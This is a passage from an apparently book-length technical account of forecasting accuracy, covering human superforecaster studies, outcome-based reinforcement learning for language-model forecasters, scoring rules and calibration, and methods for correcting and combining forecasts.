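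Some evidence points to lasting skill outside the elite teams. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) followed 743 participants over 199 events and found that their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. People with more cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness did better. But in Chang and colleagues' analysis, tests of ability and motivation, together with training and frequent updating, explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy. An organisation that wants good forecasters would therefore learn more from a scored trial than from an aptitude test.

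Selection seems to matter more than learning, although the evidence for learning is cleaner. In the middle of the period a question was open, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%. Superforecasters scored about 32% better than trained teams, but that gap reflects their effort and teammates as well as their talent. Later work cited in Atanasov (2023) suggests that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than how organisers collect or combine their forecasts.

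### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's three terms show whether forecasts became better calibrated, but not what changed in the forecasters' judgment. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error differently. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are consistently too high or consistently too low. Information is how much a forecaster's judgment reflects things relevant to the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

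They illustrate this with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the chance of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. All of the variation in those forecasts comes from information, and they still average 25%. A biased forecaster who sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 0% or 60%, which averages 30%.

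A noisy forecaster sees the first toss and an unrelated one, and mistakes them for the two tosses she is forecasting. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts average 25%, the true probability of two heads, so she isn't biased. But two heads come up after only half of her 100% forecasts, and after one in six of her 0% forecasts. On a reliability diagram, she would look badly overconfident. Her Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, is 0.25, twice that of the person who saw only the first toss. Saying 25% every time would have given her a better score of 0.19.

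The model counts overconfidence as noise rather than bias, so training that makes people's forecasts less extreme will show up in the results as noise reduction.

For real events, the model imagines adding up every signal for and against the event to give a hidden total $Z^*$. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, $Z$:

$$Z^* \sim N(\mu^*,\,1), \qquad Z \sim N(\mu^*+\mu,\;\gamma+\delta), \qquad \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*) = \gamma$$

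Here $N$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and $\mu^*$ sets the base rate. Bias is $\mu$, noise is $\delta$, and information is $\gamma$, which runs from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The forecaster then states the probability

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they knew about these errors they would correct for them, and nobody could detect them from the forecasts.

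Nobody can observe $Z$ or $Z^*$ either, but bias, information and noise affect the data differently. Bias shifts the average forecast away from the base rate, information makes forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes, and noise adds variation unrelated to the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups at once. They start by treating all parameter values as equally likely, then update those probabilities according to how well the values explain the forecasts and outcomes.

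The difference between two groups' Brier scores is divided up by changing one group's bias, information and noise to the other group's values, one at a time. The contribution of each change depends on the order, since removing noise helps a well-informed forecaster more than a poorly informed one, so the contributions are averaged over all six possible orders.

They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, and forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and such a change happened about 19% of the time. The table shows how much each part lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

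| Intervention | Bias | Information | Noise | Noise as share of gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

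The project designed its training to correct biases, but nearly all of the estimated gain came from reducing noise. This fits the finding that training mainly lowered people's confidence. Working in teams also reduced bias, which for most groups was a tendency to expect too much change. Superforecasters had more information than anyone else, but that accounted for the smallest part of their advantage. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owed their advantage more to discipline than to unusually clever reading of the news.

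That conclusion needs some caution. Choosing people for their low Brier scores automatically favours those with little noise, so the last row doesn't show that anybody became less noisy. Noise is also defined as whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain, so a poor fit could inflate it, although the method recovered the right values in simulations. The model also underestimates the superforecasters' advantage. In the model, their score is about a third better than the trained teams', but the actual scores were 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.14 for trained teams, a difference of about 40%.

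In the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, and their average forecasts were below the base rate. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were pushing small probabilities to zero to gain places in the ranking. Of the events that superforecasters gave less than a 5% chance five days before the question resolved, about 1% happened. That comparison covered 140 questions, so 1% is a single event and only weak evidence.

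In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging several people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. The project's best method for combining forecasts then extremized the result, moving the combined probability away from 50%.

### Long horizons, rare events and questions without answers

According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the tournament tested forecasts over a few weeks to several months. No question in the first three years stayed open for more than 549 days. Even over these periods, superforecasters' scores were more than three times as bad in the first week of a question as in the last. These results don't show that superforecasters would be calibrated about events ten years away. Tetlock's experts were most overconfident on long-term questions, and a forecaster who has to wait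 ten years for each outcome can't build up a record worth checking.

Very rare events are also missing, because IARPA tried to leave out questions with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Including them would have shown little about how well calibrated forecasters are on such events. If a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is 2%, it takes about 400 independent forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors, which is more than the total number of questions in the first three years.

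Individual surprises are even less informative. One question in 2011 asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, where 2 is the worst possible score, and untrained individuals did slightly better at 1.31, but the trained teams may still have reasoned well.

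For 72 of the 344 questions, forecasters gave probabilities under two different conditions. One question asked whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would do so if the committee added none. Only the forecast for the condition that came true could be scored, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the other condition without the mistake ever appearing in their record. A government choosing between policies often needs to know what would happen under that other condition.

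## Training a language model on how events turned out

The average forecaster in IARPA's tournament answered 65 questions and often waited months for the results. A language model can train on thousands of questions in one run because the questions can be about past events, as long as nothing the model reads reveals the outcomes.

For each question, the model gives a probability, and a program scores it against what happened. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make better-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the score an outcome reward and the general method reinforcement learning.

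### Making practice questions from old news

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe one way to train a language model on how events turned out. They choose a date and use only news published by then to write yes-or-no questions about the following days or weeks. The model in training reads each question, along with articles from before that date, and gives a forecast. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads later articles and decides whether the event happened, without seeing the forecast. Turtel and colleagues drop any question it can't decide with high confidence. They use only events that resolved after the date when the first model's original training text ends, so that model can't have memorized the answers.

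The questions have to come from old articles too, because a question can give away its own answer. Someone who knows that a minister resigned is much more likely to ask whether he would. Collecting questions from a forecasting site can cause the same problem. If researchers download every question that has an answer by June, a question about whether the minister will resign by December will be included only if he has already resigned. The test set in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore included only questions whose original closing date had passed.

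Search tools can also leak outcomes, since web pages can carry the wrong date or none at all. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes three filters for a model that searches the web during training. The first blocks prediction markets, sites such as Polymarket where people bet on events. The second removes pages and lines dated after the cutoff. The third uses a small language model to check whether any remaining result reveals the outcome. Filters like these reduce leakage, but it is hard to prove that they catch everything.

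For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested it on 500 questions made in the same way and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates in February 2025 or later.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier score, generated | ECE, generated |
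| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

On the Metaculus questions, the untrained model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. After training, the model beat one seven times its size. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model helped much less than training, with a Brier score of 0.239 on Metaculus and a slightly worse ECE.

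If its forecasts were evenly spread, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.045 on 500 questions and 0.058 on 293, purely by chance. The trained model's ECE was close to this chance level on the generated questions but not on the Metaculus questions.

In the laboratory, people learned little about their calibration from outcomes alone, probably because few of them kept a tally. Training a language model on outcomes has the same effect as keeping a tally, because each outcome shifts the model's parameters slightly and the shifts add up over thousands of questions.

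### Comparing forecasts of the same event

The model makes several rollouts for each question, four in this case. A rollout is one chain of reasoning with a forecast at the end. The program gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, which here is its log score, and subtracts the average reward $\bar{r}$ of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The result is the rollout's advantage. The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It adjusts the probability of every word in the rollout, although only the final number affects the reward, so a bad argument that happens to end in a good number also becomes more likely.

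Subtracting the average score removes much of the effect of luck. If an event with a 5% chance happens, every sensible rollout scores badly, but the update depends only on the differences between their scores.

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek developed this approach for mathematics and called it group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The standard version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which keeps the updates at a similar size from one problem to the next. This does little harm when a problem has a fixed answer, because the right answer still gets the highest reward. But when an event could go either way, the division changes which forecast gets the highest reward on average.

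Suppose the true chance of an event is 20% and two rollouts produce forecasts of 10% and 30%. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| | If it happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) | On average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for saying 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.17 |
| Reward for saying 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Advantage of the 10% forecast | −0.16 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Same advantage after the division | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |

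Both forecasts are ten points off, and their average rewards are equal. The 10% forecast gains a little four times out of five and loses four times as much the remaining time. Without the division, these gains and losses cancel, and training favours neither forecast. The division makes each gain and loss the same size, so training favours the 10% forecast because it gains more often.

The division can favor an extreme forecast over an honest one. If one rollout gives an honest forecast of 20% and the other gives 1%, the honest forecast has the better expected score, and without the division its average advantage is +0.018. With the division, its average advantage is −0.6, and the 1% forecast's is +0.6.

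Sampling more rollouts doesn't solve the problem. Ye and colleagues show that in a very large group, the update pushes the model towards a distorted probability. For a yes-or-no event it is

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}$$

Here $q$ is the true chance given the evidence, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. If half of the rollouts predict 10% and half predict 30%, $\sigma_1$ is 0.16 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.04, so the model moves towards 6% instead of 20%.

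The forecast keeps falling even after it reaches 6%. When the rollouts are all close to some probability $p$, the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $p/(1-p)$ under any smooth proper scoring rule. The odds of the distorted target are then the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. A true chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so the target's odds are always a quarter of the model's, and training keeps lowering the forecast towards 0%. If the true chance is above 50%, the forecast rises towards 100% in the same way.

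### The division in practice

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this on artificial data in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They made up 20 categories of question, each with its own chance of a "yes", and trained a very simple model that could output any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, it ended up outputting 1% for every category with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions' forecasts were on the right side of 50% equally often, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

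They then trained a small language model to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a cell in biological experiments. The model's expected calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other training algorithms that don't use this division also gave good calibration.

Forecasts of world events were also more extreme with the division. In the 2025 work on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Such forecasts are sometimes justified, but many of these were exactly 0% or 100%. One gave a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press conference with the French president.

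Removing the division sometimes made the model produce gibberish or switch between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this and extended the training to about 110,000 questions. They showed the model each question only once, because repeated passes taught it the answers. On 1,265 test questions, the Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.192 and the ECE from 0.089 to 0.054. Polymarket's prices did better, at 0.151 and 0.043. The model was therefore approaching the market's calibration, but its forecasts were still much worse at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

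Ye and colleagues found the same fault on questions with more than two possible answers. The division worsened the Brier and log scores, mainly through Murphy's reliability term, but the answer the model rated most likely was right about as often as before.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

Even without the division, a single outcome is a noisy signal. When an event with a 20% chance happens, the update favours forecasts that were too high, and such errors cancel out only over many similar questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this an obstacle in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, because many events have few close parallels. They add that a model can earn a good reward on a yes-or-no question without reasoning well, and suggest also scoring it on related subquestions.

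*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) reports a failure that may have come from this noise. Levy trained models on resolved questions from two forecasting sites and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models ended up forecasting 50% every time.

A simpler experiment used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for getting close to the answer, and after 512 problems it was right about 75% of the time. For another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance, drew a random "yes" or "no" with that chance, and rewarded the model based on the draw. That model was right about 65% of the time on average, no better than a model rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format.

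Levy had more success with small models when the reward depended on how closely their forecasts matched the current Polymarket price. A price of 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a chance of about 20%, which is far more informative than a single yes-or-no outcome. But a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes, and it can't train on events that nobody bets on.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets not removing the division by the standard deviation from the outcome-based experiments and says this weakens their results. But the division usually pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it may not explain why the models settled there. Other researchers have since trained models successfully on outcomes, which suggests that the noise is manageable with enough questions and a suitable algorithm.

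### Which scoring rule works best

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but training stops long before a model gives that forecast on every question. Until then, the choice of rule affects how strongly training corrects different errors. Suppose a model forecasts 1% in one rollout and 5% in another, and the event happens. Under the Brier score, the difference between the two rewards is about twice what it would be for forecasts of 48% and 52%. Under the log score, it is about 20 times as large, so a log reward corrects overconfident low forecasts much more strongly.

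In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained each version on the same 7,076 news questions, with eight rollouts per question and no division by the standard deviation. The test set had 965 questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The last row of the table is for a forecaster who gives every question a 28.5% chance of "yes".

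| Reward | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| Always the base rate | 0.204 | 0 |

Before forecasting training, GPT-OSS-120B beat the base rate by only 0.018. That seems typical of models without such training. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test on Polymarket questions, four of Anthropic's Claude models beat the base rate by 0.02 to 0.03, while a small Qwen model did worse than the base rate. Training GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier reward more than doubled its margin, to 0.039, and raised its skill against the base rate from about 9% to 19%.

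Four of the five rules cut the calibration error by nearly half or more. The exception was Beta(8,8), which gives too little reward for honesty at low probabilities to teach the model much about unlikely events.

The differences among the other four rules may be due to chance, because each version in the table comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times each. The log reward then had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, reversing the order in the table. It was also still better calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, but its worst run was no better than a typical run with the Brier reward.

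In estimates from the bias-information-noise model, most of the gain from training came from less bias, for both the log and Brier rewards. Training people in the Good Judgment Project had mainly reduced noise. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model's probabilities had tended to be too high.

The models may therefore have learned partly that questions made from news in this way usually resolve "no". In the training set, 27.0% of questions resolved "yes", almost the same share as in the test set, so learning this would have helped on the test. It would make forecasts worse on a set of questions where most events happen. The earlier gains on Metaculus questions show that outcome training can help with questions from another source, but they don't rule out this explanation, because those questions may also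 have usually resolved "no".

Three of the comparison's five authors also have a commercial interest in it, because they work at Lightning Rod Labs, which made the questions with its proprietary software. The other two, Satopää and Tetlock, are academics. The company's staff wrote *Future-as-Label* too. Bereket and Leskovec at Stanford independently confirmed that removing the division matters, but somebody else still needs to test the ranking of the five rules.

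Weather models can learn from a proper score more directly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, as a suitable score for temperature forecasts, which cover a range of values. The CRPS takes the Brier score for "the temperature will be no higher than $x$" and adds it up over every value of $x$. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained its AIFS-CRPS model on a version of this score. The model adds random noise to its calculations to produce a set of forecasts, and training improves the score of the whole set against the observed weather. Because the score changes smoothly with the model's output, the training algorithm can calculate which way to move each parameter. It can't do this for a language model's forecast, which depends on a series of randomly chosen words, so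 trainers have to sample rollouts and compare them. In the centre's tests, AIFS-CRPS beat its physics-based forecasts for most variables and lead times in the medium range, which extends to about two weeks.

### Why rewarding right answers isn't enough

Most language models that learn to reason are trained with a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 on average and admitting ignorance earns 0, so training encourages it to guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a model can claim to be certain of everything without a penalty.

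Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence. The method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by stating confidence $p$, and that reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

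A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Combining the correctness reward with a log penalty doesn't fully solve this problem, because a deliberately wrong answer would still score higher whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Yes-or-no forecasting avoids the problem because the trainers choose the event and the model chooses only the probability.

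Damani and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. The table also gives averages for six other sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia.

| Reward | Right, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Right, other sets | ECE, other sets |
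| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered the model's calibration error on HotpotQA because the model got more questions right, but its confidence stayed far too high. It was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 37 points, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. On the other sets, where its accuracy barely changed, calibration got worse. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

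The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the error still averaged 21 points. The weather forecasters in St. Louis had also done worse on an unfamiliar kind of question. Training on maths improved calibration less. The ECE on maths problems was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after training for correctness alone.

Asking a model to think about its uncertainty did not work as well as the reward. When the model trained only on correctness had to analyze its doubts in writing before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. All of these questions had known answers, so the experiment tests whether a model can judge its own knowledge. Forecasting also involves uncertainty about the world that more knowledge would not remove.

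### Learning to look for evidence

In the news experiments, the model received articles instead of searching for them, so training could improve how it read but not how it searched. Ye and colleagues trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, to do both. They had it forecast 1,028 past Polymarket events from several dates before each one resolved, for a total of 3,965 forecasting tasks. In each task, the model could search only news from before the forecast date, and its reward depended on how the event turned out.

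On events from March to May 2026, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. On the first set, the untrained model did only slightly better than assigning equal probability to every outcome, which scores 0.771. The trained model came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger commercial model from early 2026, which scored 0.624 with the same search tools.

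Training the model to forecast each event at several dates worked better than training it on one date per event, which scored 0.668 on the first set. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, at 0.072, and fell to 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model keep notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because training didn't reward it for notes that improved later forecasts.

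Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had become better at searching or at judging what it found. They saved the articles each version had retrieved, then had both versions forecast from both collections without further searching. Lower scores are better.

| Version making the forecast | Untrained version's articles | Trained version's articles | No articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
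| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, while better judgment improved it by about 0.06. When neither version had any articles, the trained one still scored about 0.035 better. More than half of the gain in judgment may therefore come from more sensible starting probabilities, and the rest from better use of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better with the articles the trained version found, so its searches had become more useful in general.

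*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leakage by training a model on events that haven't happened yet. At 8 pm each day, the system gives the model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and makes four rollouts per question. The system stores these, and the next evening it looks up the answers, calculates the Brier rewards and updates the model.

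Han and colleagues ran this for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from day to day, and the ECE gradually fell. The system discarded the roughly 36% of questions that had no answer available on the evening after the forecast, leaving about 2,600 over the eight days. Waiting longer would save some of them and allow questions about events further in the future, but it would delay the feedback.

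Han and colleagues also didn't block the models from searching prediction markets, so some of the improvement may come from learning to find other people's probabilities. Copying a market's odds is a sensible way to forecast, but it would be of little use on a question that no market covers.

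## Correcting and combining forecasts after they are made

A forecaster's probabilities can be corrected afterwards, instead of training the forecaster to give better ones. Weather services do this with the output of their computer models, and people who build language-model forecasters use much the same method.

### Learning from a weather model's past errors

Small errors in weather measurements can grow into large errors in a forecast, so weather services run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble. The simplest way to get a probability from an ensemble is to count how many runs produce the event. If 5 of 15 runs produce more than 5 mm of rain, the forecast chance of that much rain is one in three.

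Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008), in *Probabilistic Forecast Calibration Using ECMWF and GFS Ensemble Reforecasts. Part II*, found that these counts were badly calibrated. They tested a 2005 European model and a 1998 American one on 12-hour rainfall across the United States. For rain of more than 5 mm, both did worse than the local base rate. The runs were too similar, especially in the first days of a forecast, so the probabilities were overconfident.

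To correct them, Hamill and colleagues used an archive of past forecasts to fit a formula that turned the average and spread of the 15 runs into a probability. The corrected forecasts were much better calibrated and gave high probabilities less often. For rain of more than 1 mm, a corrected forecast made three days ahead was about as good as an uncorrected one made a day and a half ahead. Corrected forecasts from the old American model were also better than uncorrected forecasts from the European one.

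They also compared two archives of past forecasts. One held only the previous 30 days. The other covered the autumns of 1982 to 2001, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had created it by running its 2005 model on those dates. For rain of more than 1 mm, the 30-day archive worked nearly as well as the long one. For more than 10 mm, it was far worse. A forecast made half a day ahead and corrected with the 30-day archive was only as good as one made two days ahead and corrected with the long archive.

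Rare events need a longer archive because a short one contains few of them. Hamill and colleagues pooled each place with ten others that had similar rainfall, so 30 days gave 330 cases. If light rain falls in 20% of periods and heavy rain in 2%, about 66 of those cases would have light rain and about seven would have heavy rain, perhaps all from one or two storms. The long archive gave about 3,000 cases, of which about 60 would have heavy rain. Without pooling, even 20 years of weekly forecasts were too few, and the formula produced odd local patches, such as a near-zero chance of heavy rain in part of western Nebraska.

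### Platt scaling

The same kind of correction works on a single stated probability. Platt scaling converts the probability $p$ to log odds, multiplies by a number $a$, adds a number $b$, and converts the result back to a probability $p'$:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

A forecast of 30% has odds of 3 to 7 and log odds of −0.85. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 gives −1.27, which is a probability of about 22%. A multiplier above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps if the forecaster is too cautious, while one below 1 moves them towards 50%, which helps if the forecaster is overconfident. Adding $b$ moves every forecast in the same direction, which helps if the forecaster's probabilities are generally too high or too low.

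| Original forecast | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 1.73 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 22% | 19% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% | 98% |

Forecaster C from the earlier example said 5% and 95% when the right numbers were 20% and 80%. A multiplier of 0.47 fixes both.

With a positive multiplier, Platt scaling never changes the order of the forecasts, and if $b$ is zero, it never moves a forecast across 50%. In that case, a multiplier of 1.5 lowers a 40% forecast to 35%, which makes the error larger if 40% was already too low.

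### Why averages are too cautious

Averaging several forecasts of the same event reduces error for a purely arithmetical reason. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of $n$ forecasts and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the average of the individual Brier scores. The average forecast scores better than this by exactly the last term, which measures how much the forecasts disagree. For example, forecasts of 0% and 100% score 0.5 on average, while their average, 50%, scores 0.25, whether or not the event happens.

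Averaging helps even when all the forecasts come from one model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs a language model ten times on each question, each time with its own news search. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test for forecasting systems, a single run had a Brier score of 0.118 and the average of ten had 0.114. On a harder set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs. Having another language model read the ten answers and merge them was worse than simple averaging, because that model gave too much weight to outliers. Merging did better than averaging, with a score of 0.1125, only when the model could run new searches to settle the disagreements.

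But the average of several good forecasts is often too close to 50%. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a separate clue that would raise it to 70%. Each is right to say 70% given their own clue, and the average is also 70%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 each time, and get 49 to 9, or 84%.

Extremizing, which the Good Judgment Project applied to its combined human forecasts, corrects for this. Alur and colleagues show that one common version, which averages the log odds and then multiplies the average by a constant, is the same as Platt scaling with $b$ set to zero. In the example, the right multiplier is 2. If both forecasters had read the same article, it would be 1, because the second forecast would add nothing. Alur and colleagues use √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining forecasts whose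 overlap is unknown.

Extremizing away from 50% can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20% and two forecasters with separate clues both say 30%. Each has found a reason to think the event is more likely than usual, and combining their clues gives about 42%. Multiplying the log odds of their forecast by 1.73 lowers it to 19%. In many question sets, about 70% of questions resolve "no", so this could matter in practice.

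### How many bots to combine

Combining more forecasts helps less when they share the same errors. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that different language models do make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models. So the best team may not consist of the best individual forecasters. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites a similar finding, that individual accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a combination performs.

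Metaculus tested team size in its spring 2026 tournament for bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. It ranked 173 bots on one set of questions, then combined the top two, the top three and so on, and compared each team with a team of ten human Pro forecasters on 99 other questions. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The score was 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

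The top bot alone scored −4.5, which means it typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 4% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. Teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger than that, then levelled off at about 50 bots. A team of four scored best, but the differences among the small teams could easily be due to chance.

Each bot added to the team had a lower rank than the ones before it, so the test can't separate the effect of team size from the effect of weaker members. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but a majority of them can move it a lot. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result from a contest to predict how well new ventures would do. Every combination of evaluators did worse than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding weak evaluators often made the predictions worse. This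 is consistent with the arithmetic, which guarantees only that an average beats its typical member. It is hard to pick the best forecaster in advance, so a small team of strong ones is useful.

Combining forecasts from many models can still give respectable results. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. The comparison used only 31 questions, so it could have detected only a large difference.

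### Too cautious or too confident?

Alur and colleagues say that language models hedge, giving 60% when they should say 85%, and suggest that training on human ratings causes this. In one example, a model judging whether a swimming world record would stand for another month arrived at 98%, then took off a point to allow for unknowns. Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and the index did rise. But the model had put the historical frequency at about 61%, so 60% was a reasonable forecast, and a single rise doesn't show that it was too low.

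The scores are better evidence. A multiplier of 1.73 improved the system's Brier score on the ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. In hindsight, the best multiplier was 2.27. However, the best multiplier for the median forecasts of a group of superforecasters on the same questions was 1.72, and they, unlike the model, had not been trained on human ratings. Some of the apparent hedging may therefore come from combining forecasts rather than from a habit of language models. The model's higher multiplier still suggests some extra caution, since ten runs of one model probably share more information than several people do.

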